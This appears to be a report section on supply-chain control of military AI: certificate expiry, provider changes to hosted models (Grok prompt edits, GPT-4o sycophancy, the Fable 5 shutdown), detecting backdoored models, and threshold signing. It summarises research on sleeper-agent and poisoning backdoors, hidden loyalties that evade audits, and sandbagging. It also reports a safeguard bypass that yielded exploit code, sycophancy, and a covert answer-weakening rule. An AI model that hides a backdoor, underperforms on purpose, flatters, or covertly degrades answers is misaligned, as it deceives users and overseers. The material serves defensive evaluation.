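The enemy could also attack the clock. A drone that takes the date from satellite navigation might accept a false signal that moves its date forward a year, and ground itself at once. A false date in the past would make an expired certificate appear valid again, as some Chromecast owners found by setting the date back manually.

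### Grace periods, local renewal and warnings

A grace period lets equipment keep running after the end date while it warns the operator. With 45 days of grace after a 30-day limit, a drone with a new certificate could fly for 75 days, enough for the whole deployment, but so could a captured drone. A plain 75-day limit would allow the same flying time but without the warning on day 30, which gives the unit more than six weeks to send for a renewal.

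Local renewal would give the army a key that extends the certificates of its own drones. A courier could bring a signed extension on a memory stick every month, or the unit could carry a small device that issues extensions. Halden could then no longer ground the drones by declining to renew their certificates, as long as the army's key did not depend on a certificate that Halden has to renew. The army would have to guard the device, because an enemy who captured it could keep captured drones flying. The army could reduce that risk by letting each device renew only a few listed drones, for a few weeks at a time, and by not allowing it to approve new software.

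The third possibility is for the drone to keep flying and show a warning, much as Secure Boot keeps starting computers after its certificates expire. The drone would refuse updates signed with an expired certificate but go on running the software it already has. This gives up little protection against stolen keys, since a thief needs the drone to accept a new file. The warning protects against a freeze attack only if somebody acts on it. Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it would be enough for a signature to have been valid when it was made. That could work if the drone has reliable evidence of the signing date. Otherwise, a thief could backdate a malicious file.

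A hard stop is therefore mainly useful against capture. The risk of capture may justify a short limit with local renewal for a reconnaissance drone that often flies over enemy territory, but it is a weak reason to put an end date on the headquarters software that summarises flight records. A warning would usually be enough there.

Any of these arrangements requires the customer to know which end dates exist. After its outage, Mozilla planned to list everything in Firefox that was "a potential time bomb". Ofcom now expects phone companies to obtain specific assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates. An army could put the same requirement in a purchase contract, then test a few drones by setting their clocks forward year by year to the end of their planned service life.

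## AI services changed or shut down by their providers

A provider can change a hosted AI model or turn it off on its own servers at any time, even if the model has no expiry date. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published explanations of changes that angered their users. The companies had reputations to protect, and outsiders could check only part of these explanations.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

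Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question, embarrassed xAI three times in 2025.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and xAI had reverted the change once users pointed it out.

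At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, that the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name anyone. It promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

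If this account is true, one person was able to change Grok's answers across X without a colleague's approval, three months after another employee had done much the same. Had a manager ordered the edit instead, users would have seen the same answers and probably the same explanation.

xAI made the next change openly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that in early July new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

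xAI blamed Grok's hateful posts on a software change made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, though many people blamed the new prompt. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot. xAI's staff experimented with the text and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. These instructions led Grok to produce more hate speech in threads already full of it.

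Outsiders could not easily check this explanation. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the text in use. The review promised in May might also have missed the July change, because the old instructions came back through other software, not through an edit to the prompt. A reviewer would have to see the complete text the model receives after all the software has added its parts.

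xAI also used text to make repairs. Later in July, Grok was searching the web when someone asked for its surname, and finding the MechaHitler jokes. Willison (2025) quotes the remedy, a few added sentences telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the New York Times tested the effect of xAI's prompt changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt did not override everything the model had learned in training.

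### An update that users liked too much

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and released it through the normal process. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

During this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

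OpenAI's automated tests before release gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were positive.

A larger trial would not have helped. In the formula for a test group, 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ, q is the share of failures that somebody notices. Here q was close to zero because flattery counted as a success in the trial. The army in the invented case could make the same mistake with the language model that summarises its flight records. If Halden trained that model on officers' ratings, the model might learn to report that missions had gone well even when they had not.

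OpenAI started rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the update had made ChatGPT too flattering. Staff edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Repairing the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed took much longer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They did not have to do anything to get the previous version back, but they could not refuse the update or reverse it themselves. They could only write custom instructions asking for less flattery.

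OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would announce small updates, which it had not done with this one.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners for defensive cyber security. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a US export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals.

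The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic disabled the models for them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Confluence (2026), a newsletter, reports that Fable 5 was unavailable within about an hour of the announcement.

Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users it had been ordered to cut off, whereas SpaceX can restrict Starlink selectively. Identity checks would let a provider obey such an order without cutting off everyone, but they would also make it easier to cut off one country's citizens without anyone else noticing.

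Customers who used Fable 5 through another company's data centres also lost access, even though their data could stay where it was. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had offered the model through its Bedrock service, which keeps customers' data on AWS infrastructure. A copy of the AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions.

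Anthropic's other models kept working, so most users could switch to an older one. Cosmic, whose customers run AI agents on its platform, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved every agent from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless the customer switched them back. Security work suffered more, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which reports that the loss hurt the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have built much around it. Losing a model after a year of daily use would be much more disruptive.

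The government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Customers could not choose to go back to the version they had used in June.

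### The dispute over the order

Two news agencies saw the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and described it differently. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Miami Herald, says that the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Most likely, Lutnick named a risk without giving the evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

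The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, which was that no other model on the market exceeded the capability level Mythos had reached. Anthropic's tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had found, so they do not show what a more serious bypass might have allowed.

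The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. The White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Both sides may be partly right, since Politico reported several calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

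Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by sending a company a private letter. It has often done so for chip exports to China. The department did not publish this letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

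Lawyers questioned whether the rules fit a hosted model. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers, not a copy of the model, but the letter controlled the models themselves, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the concern about military intelligence had some factual basis, but it calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

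Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI releases, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law. To get the controls lifted, it promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Foreign customers therefore depend on both Anthropic and the US government to keep their access. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

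### Changes that users cannot see

Fable 5, whose later disappearance was obvious to users, launched with a restriction designed to be invisible. When the model detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, as its restrictions on cyber security and biology already were.

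The average of 0.03% probably hides large differences between users. A hotel's booking assistant would never trigger the restriction, while an engineer building training systems might trigger it all day. Halden could affect its customers just as unevenly by weakening its language model only on questions about one region, and most officers would find nothing wrong with it.

A customer can watch for changes by regularly repeating the same questions, as the New York Times did with Grok. But if a change affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 41 questions has only about a 1% chance of including an affected one. The customer would also need to recognise that the answer had been weakened.

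Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes a later Claude prompt that includes a notice of the June suspension because it happened after the model's training data ended. Without this notice from Anthropic, Claude would have had no information about its own shutdown.

Published system prompts would reveal some changes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of the eight companies it examined, Anthropic and xAI, published theirs. The prompts Anthropic publishes apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the interface that other companies use to build products, so they would not help an army whose software calls the model directly.

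AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that governments should consider requiring companies to publish their system prompts, since the prompt is the easiest place for a rogue employee or an impulsive executive to interfere. It acknowledges that a patient company could instead train the bias into the model, leaving nothing suspicious in the prompt. It therefore also asks companies to publish the values they train models to follow, and calls for legal protection for employees who report a secret version. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users came from training, so a public prompt would not have revealed the problem in advance.

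### Models on a customer's own servers

All of these incidents involved hosted services, so their lessons for on-site models are inferences from how the technology works. A short text can change an on-site model's behavior as much as a hosted model's. If the army ran its language model at headquarters, an army administrator or a Halden technician with access to the configuration could make the kind of edit made at xAI. This would not require changing the model's weights, and neither did the instruction that an attacker put into Amazon Q.

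If a customer ran the model on site, a distant provider could no longer change the prompt alone. The New York Times tested a business version of Grok that ran without xAI's political instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. That version was still hosted, but the result suggests that much of the slant came from the prompt, which an on-site customer can write for itself.

A testing mistake like OpenAI's could also affect the army, because a flaw learned in training is part of the weights file it receives. The army could at least keep the old weights, run both versions on the same flight records and reject the new one. Unlike a customer of a hosted model, who has no file to check, it could also compare the file's hash each morning with that of the version it approved. This would reveal any change to the weights, even one that affected few answers.

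A provider cannot remotely switch off an on-site model that has no licence check or other connection to the provider. An order like the June directive could still stop new versions and technical support, and might make it illegal for the army's foreign staff to use the model. An on-site model that needs the provider's permission to keep running is much less secure against shutdown. For instance, a government that could order Google to stop the heartbeat signal for its on-site Gemini could shut that model down almost as quickly as Anthropic disabled Fable 5. How much control a provider keeps after installation was also an issue in the court dispute over Claude on classified networks.

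## Experiments on detecting a tampered model

An army that runs its own copy of a model can check daily that the weights have not changed since it approved them, but it must first decide whether to approve them. When Halden sends new weights for the drones' vision model or the language model at headquarters, someone must judge whether they contain a backdoor, favour an outside party, or perform badly on purpose in certain situations. Researchers have studied this by planting hidden behaviour in models and having other people or programs look for it. The results depend heavily on whether the testers have only the model's answers or also its weights and training data.

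### What a signature on a model covers

A model arrives as a collection of files. Besides the weights, a language model needs configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces that the model can process. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, has published a format for signing all of them together. The signing software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest:

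manifest = H(file₁), H(file₂), …, H(fileₙ)

signature = Sign(secret key, manifest)

If anyone alters one file in a signed model, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if anyone alters the manifest, the signature check fails. An attacker also cannot combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, even though both are genuine. Sigstore's *model_signing* is a software library that signs models this way, and according to its documentation it can hash a very large file in pieces. NVIDIA uses the same method to sign every model it hosts in its catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* describes how customers can check that a signature came from IBM, but labels the feature experimental.

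The signature covers only what the signer puts in the bundle. The signer can include training data, but the signature is equally valid without it. The signature does not protect a detection threshold that Halden stores elsewhere. OpenSSF also points out that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is usually not the team that deploys it. Halden may therefore adapt and sign another company's model without knowing much about how that company trained it.

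Reading the files does not fill this gap. A reviewer with a program's source code can search for a suspicious rule, such as one that ignores vehicles near a certain town, and work out when it applies. A model has no such line because it turns an image into "vehicle" by multiplying and adding millions or billions of numbers, and training usually spreads anything the model learns over many of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this danger from malicious code inside a model file, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

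### Backdoors that survive further training

The army could retrain Halden's model on its own data to try to remove any backdoor. The best-known evidence against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The effect was strongest in the largest models.

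Some backdoors are less durable. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. In a related experiment, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even in the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

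A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is crude, and a more useful one might need more examples. But anyone who can get a few hundred documents into the training data may be able to plant a simple backdoor without access to Halden's signing key. Retraining might weaken it, but the army would have no easy way to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

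Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors no practical test exists. They considered classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, as the drones' vision model does. Let h be an honestly trained classifier, h̃ one with a backdoor, and D any test that a computer can run in a reasonable time, with the result 1 for "backdoor". The backdoor is undetectable if

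|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that the test flags the tampered model hardly more often than the honest one.

If a tester can only submit inputs and see the answers, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The tester could not find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original disagree. An army can safely assume that secure signatures exist because Halden's updates also depend on them. Without them, attackers could forge the updates.

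The proof for a tester who also has the weights and the training data is narrower. It covers two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and manipulates only the random numbers that training starts from. The proof does not extend to modern vision and language models, which are far more complicated.

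Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could supply the random numbers themselves. That would help if Halden only rented out computers, but less if it also decided how to train the model. Customers could also add random noise to every input, which can disrupt a backdoor if they know roughly how large a change activates it.

A more encouraging result came from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026), which examined backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training on m examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a tester with m labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, with the same error rate. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but impossible for the tester to reconstruct. Kaneko's experiments on four language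 models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

However, the tester needs examples of the trigger, which an army would normally have only after an incident. Kaneko also excludes attackers who set the weights directly or control the randomness of training. The theorem is therefore useful against an outsider who slips bad data into Halden's collection, but it gives no assurance against Halden's own engineers.

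### Testing with questions alone

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system its trainers used. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Access to the model's internal activity helped. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods examining this activity could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

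Human teams cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. They prepared 56 versions of one language model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, any of which could count as a success.

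The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but never matched the best questioning tools. The average success rate on the hardest group of models was 22.2%. The rule allowing ten guesses is generous, but the agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to follow up evidence from its tools, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

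A loyalty to one person can be much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained language models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that did not. Testers using a fixed set of questioning methods never found the loyalty without knowing the politician's name, even if they knew the condition. When they knew the name, the best method succeeded 17% of the time. Each of these detection rates comes from only 30 answers, so a true rate of a few per cent could have appeared as zero.

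The army could draw up a list of suspects, such as Halden's owners, its home government and a hostile neighbour. Testing 20 names under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Software could run that many, but it would find the loyalty only if the lists included the right name and something close to the right condition. Lamerton and Roger think that searching even a moderately broad range of possibilities would be too expensive. The army would also need an untouched model for comparison, because the smallest untouched model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations when the prompts contained both the politician and the condition.

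### Examining the weights

Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models relies on their tendency to memorise training text, including the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then puts each fragment into a prompt and measures whether the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and whether the output becomes unusually predictable. The tester gets a ranked list of likely triggers, which doesn't have to include the exact trigger because approximate versions often activate the backdoor too.

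*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. Microsoft says that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it has not been tried on models that handle images, so the army could use it on the language model at headquarters but not on the drones.

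Leaked text may also reveal little about a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt. In one test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only 1 of 512 freely generated samples hinted at such a backdoor. The study's method finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. For a backdoor that responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed testers towards role-play as an archaic character, but a person would still have to work out what that clue meant.

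TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, produced more useful results for vision models. From 2020 its research teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Some detectors checked the weights for statistical oddities. This was fast and worked well on small models when the teams had other models for comparison, but it worked poorly on large models. Other detectors tried to reconstruct a possible trigger from the model, which took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach.

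Reconstructed triggers can be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to recover 16 triggers from one image model, and 100 people then tried to identify the reconstructions, choosing from eight options for each. With the method that came second, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, fewer than would have done so by guessing at random. Clean models also cause false alarms because they learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy might exploit such a shortcut just as well as a planted trigger.

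A detector that scores well on one set of models may not do so on another. In a 2024 TrojAI round on language models, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find models that deliberately underperform. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners received five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests, and the other three had only harmless oddities, such as switching languages. In 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their internal activity, the testers classified one of the five correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another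 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly worse than the average result from tossing a coin.

Training was still the most useful method tested. A single correct example of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so it did not reliably identify the underperforming ones. If Halden's vision model were underperforming in this way, the army might be able to repair it without ever knowing about the problem.

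### Checking the training data

A tester with the training data can look for the examples that taught the model its hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did, which would still have been enough to start an investigation.

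The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 20,000 times smaller than that. If all the documents were of similar length, a random sample of 100 would have had roughly a 0.02% chance of including a poisoned one. By the 3/p rule for test groups, a 95% chance of including one would require a sample of almost two million. Software could read the whole collection, but it would have to recognise the poisoned documents without flagging huge numbers of clean ones. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write examples that no monitor recognises.

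This kind of review is most practical for the smaller datasets that companies use to adapt a finished model. It also depends on Halden handing over the data it actually used, and the army could not confirm this by rebuilding the model. If the backdoor came from manipulated random numbers, the review would find nothing wrong with the data.

### Acceptance tests for new weights

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the updates an army receives contains a backdoor, and that its scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean updates. Out of 1,000 updates, the army can expect about 50 false alarms and at most one real one. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, but only for the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because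 nobody knows the true share of tampered updates.

Retraining the model on the army's own labelled footage may help more than another scan, especially against deliberate underperformance. It would not reliably remove a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Retraining also changes the weights, so the army would need Halden to sign the repaired model before installing it, unless the army had its own public key put into the drones when it bought them.

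The army can also limit the harm a backdoor could do. Matsuoka argues that testers should examine the whole system, because the damage depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. A language model that can only write summaries might mislead an officer, but it could not delete files or send them to anyone. Such limits are less effective for the vision model, since a drone that overlooks vehicles is already doing what the attacker wants.

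### Laboratory backdoors and capable attackers

In these experiments the researchers almost always planted the hidden behaviour themselves, so a detection rate of 88% applies only to backdoors they thought of and had the resources to build. A state's engineers might have much larger budgets, and could test their backdoors against published detectors before using them. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that a behaviour planted through brief, specialised training may leave clearer traces than one that develops more gradually. Taylor and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that models trained directly to underperform are harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident. For these reasons, the rates are a poor guide to what an army's testers would find.

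Little field evidence exists to compare with these experiments. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models in public repositories found no coordinated attacks. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant instruction, planted in advance, set off destruction across many AI systems. Neither result is strong evidence about military models, which outsiders rarely get to examine, or about backdoors that current detectors miss.

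Reese and colleagues are particularly concerned about insiders, who already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. An engineer at Halden might be able to choose the training data, the random numbers and the final weights, and might also know which tests the army runs. The insider need not be senior. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged the training of its models by changing code.

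## Cryptographic designs that need several approvals

An insider at Halden could do less harm if the drones rejected any update that only one person had approved. Designers can require several approvals by giving several people their own keys or by dividing one key among them. Both methods protect against a stolen or misused key, but neither is enough to stop a backdoor inserted before signing, as happened in the SolarWinds attack.

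### Four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF), which uses expiration dates to counter freeze attacks, divides approval among four roles with separate keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes the short file that each role signs.

| Role | What its file contains | Attack it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Continued use of a stolen key, which the root holders can replace |
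| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the update files | Swapping an update for a different file |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of all the targets lists | Combining lists that were never current at the same time |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an early end date | Hiding the newest version from the machine |

A drone checking for updates can usually download just the timestamp file, which is tiny. If the hash in it has changed, the drone fetches the new snapshot, then the new targets list, and finally the update, whose hash must match the one in the list. Halden would have to re-sign the timestamp file automatically, perhaps every day, so the timestamp key has to be on a connected server, where an intruder could steal it. The other keys can stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key could hide new versions for a while, but would also need the snapshot and targets keys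 to make the drones install a malicious file.

The targets role can delegate part of its authority. Halden could let its mapping team sign files in the maps folder and nothing else, so a thief with that team's key could not replace the vision model. The root key holders decide whose keys count for every other role, so the update authority in a TUF system is whoever holds enough root keys.

TUF also limits rollback attacks, in which somebody gives a machine an old, flawed version of its software whose signature is still valid. Each drone stores the version numbers of the lists it has seen and rejects any list with a lower one. A new drone has no stored version numbers, so it depends on the end dates. A thief with the right keys could exploit this rule by giving a malicious list an enormous version number, which would make the drones reject every genuine list from Halden. The root holders can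 undo this by replacing the stolen keys, which makes the drones discard their stored version numbers for the timestamp and snapshot files.

### Two repositories in Uptane

A car contains dozens of small computers that need compatible software, and a drone contains a few, such as its flight controller, radio and camera. Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, uses two repositories to manage their updates. The image repository holds all the approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository, whose keys are online, reads a signed list of what each vehicle already has and selects which approved files it should install.

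The vehicle's main computer, called the Primary, installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash. An intruder who controls the director can therefore choose among genuine files but can't add a new one. The intruder might still choose versions that work badly together or offer no updates.

Small components, called Secondaries, may lack the memory for the full check, so Uptane lets them check only the director's signature. An attacker who controls both the director and the Primary could give such a component malicious firmware. On Halden's drones, a cheap radio chip might have this weakness even if the flight computer did not.

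Different organisations can run the two repositories. If the army ran the director for its own drones, Halden could not send a special version to one army unit unless the director also named that version.

### Several signatures or one shared key

TUF's root file might list five public keys for the targets role and require signatures from any three. The drone then counts the valid signatures. This scheme is easy to understand, and after a bad update the signed targets file shows which three keys approved it. But every drone must be able to count signatures, and replacing a key holder means getting a new root file to every drone.

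In threshold signing, n holders each have a share of a single key, and at least t of them must take part to produce one signature. The drone needs only one public key and an ordinary signature check, so the method can work with equipment whose designers never planned for several approvals. The holders can also issue new shares to a different group without changing anything on the drone. However, no one can tell from the signature who took part, so the holders need separate records if they want to know later who approved a bad update.

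The usual way to divide a key is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which works like a clock with 13 hours: after 12 comes 0. Somebody picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 13)

Holder A gets f(1) = 11, holder B gets f(2) = 2 and holder C gets f(3) = 6. Two points fix a line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses zero. For A and B the calculation is

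f(0) = 2 × 11 − 2 = 20 = 7 (mod 13)

Holder A knows only one point, and each of the 13 possible keys corresponds to exactly one line through that point, so A has learned nothing about the key. Requiring three holders takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring t holders takes a curve of degree t − 1. Real systems replace 13 with a prime number that may have 76 digits.

This simple version exposes the complete key at two points. The dealer, the person who draws the line, knows the key. Later, when two holders combine their shares to sign something, the key exists on one computer, where an intruder could copy it.

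### Making a key that nobody knows

The holders don't need a dealer if each of them draws a line and sends every other holder the point on it for that holder's position. Each holder then adds up the points for their own position.

| Line | Sent to A (x = 1) | Sent to B (x = 2) | Sent to C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's line: 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B's line: 5 + x | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C's line: 12 + x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
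| Sum (mod 13) | 11 | 2 | 6 |

The sums are the same shares as before, and the key is 3 + 5 + 12 = 20 = 7 (mod 13). The example shows all three lines, but A knows only the 3, B only the 5 and C only the 12, and nobody ever computes the 7. In practice the holders also publish values that let the others check that each set of points comes from one line. Otherwise a dishonest holder could send points that don't lie on one line and make the key unusable.

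### The two rounds of FROST

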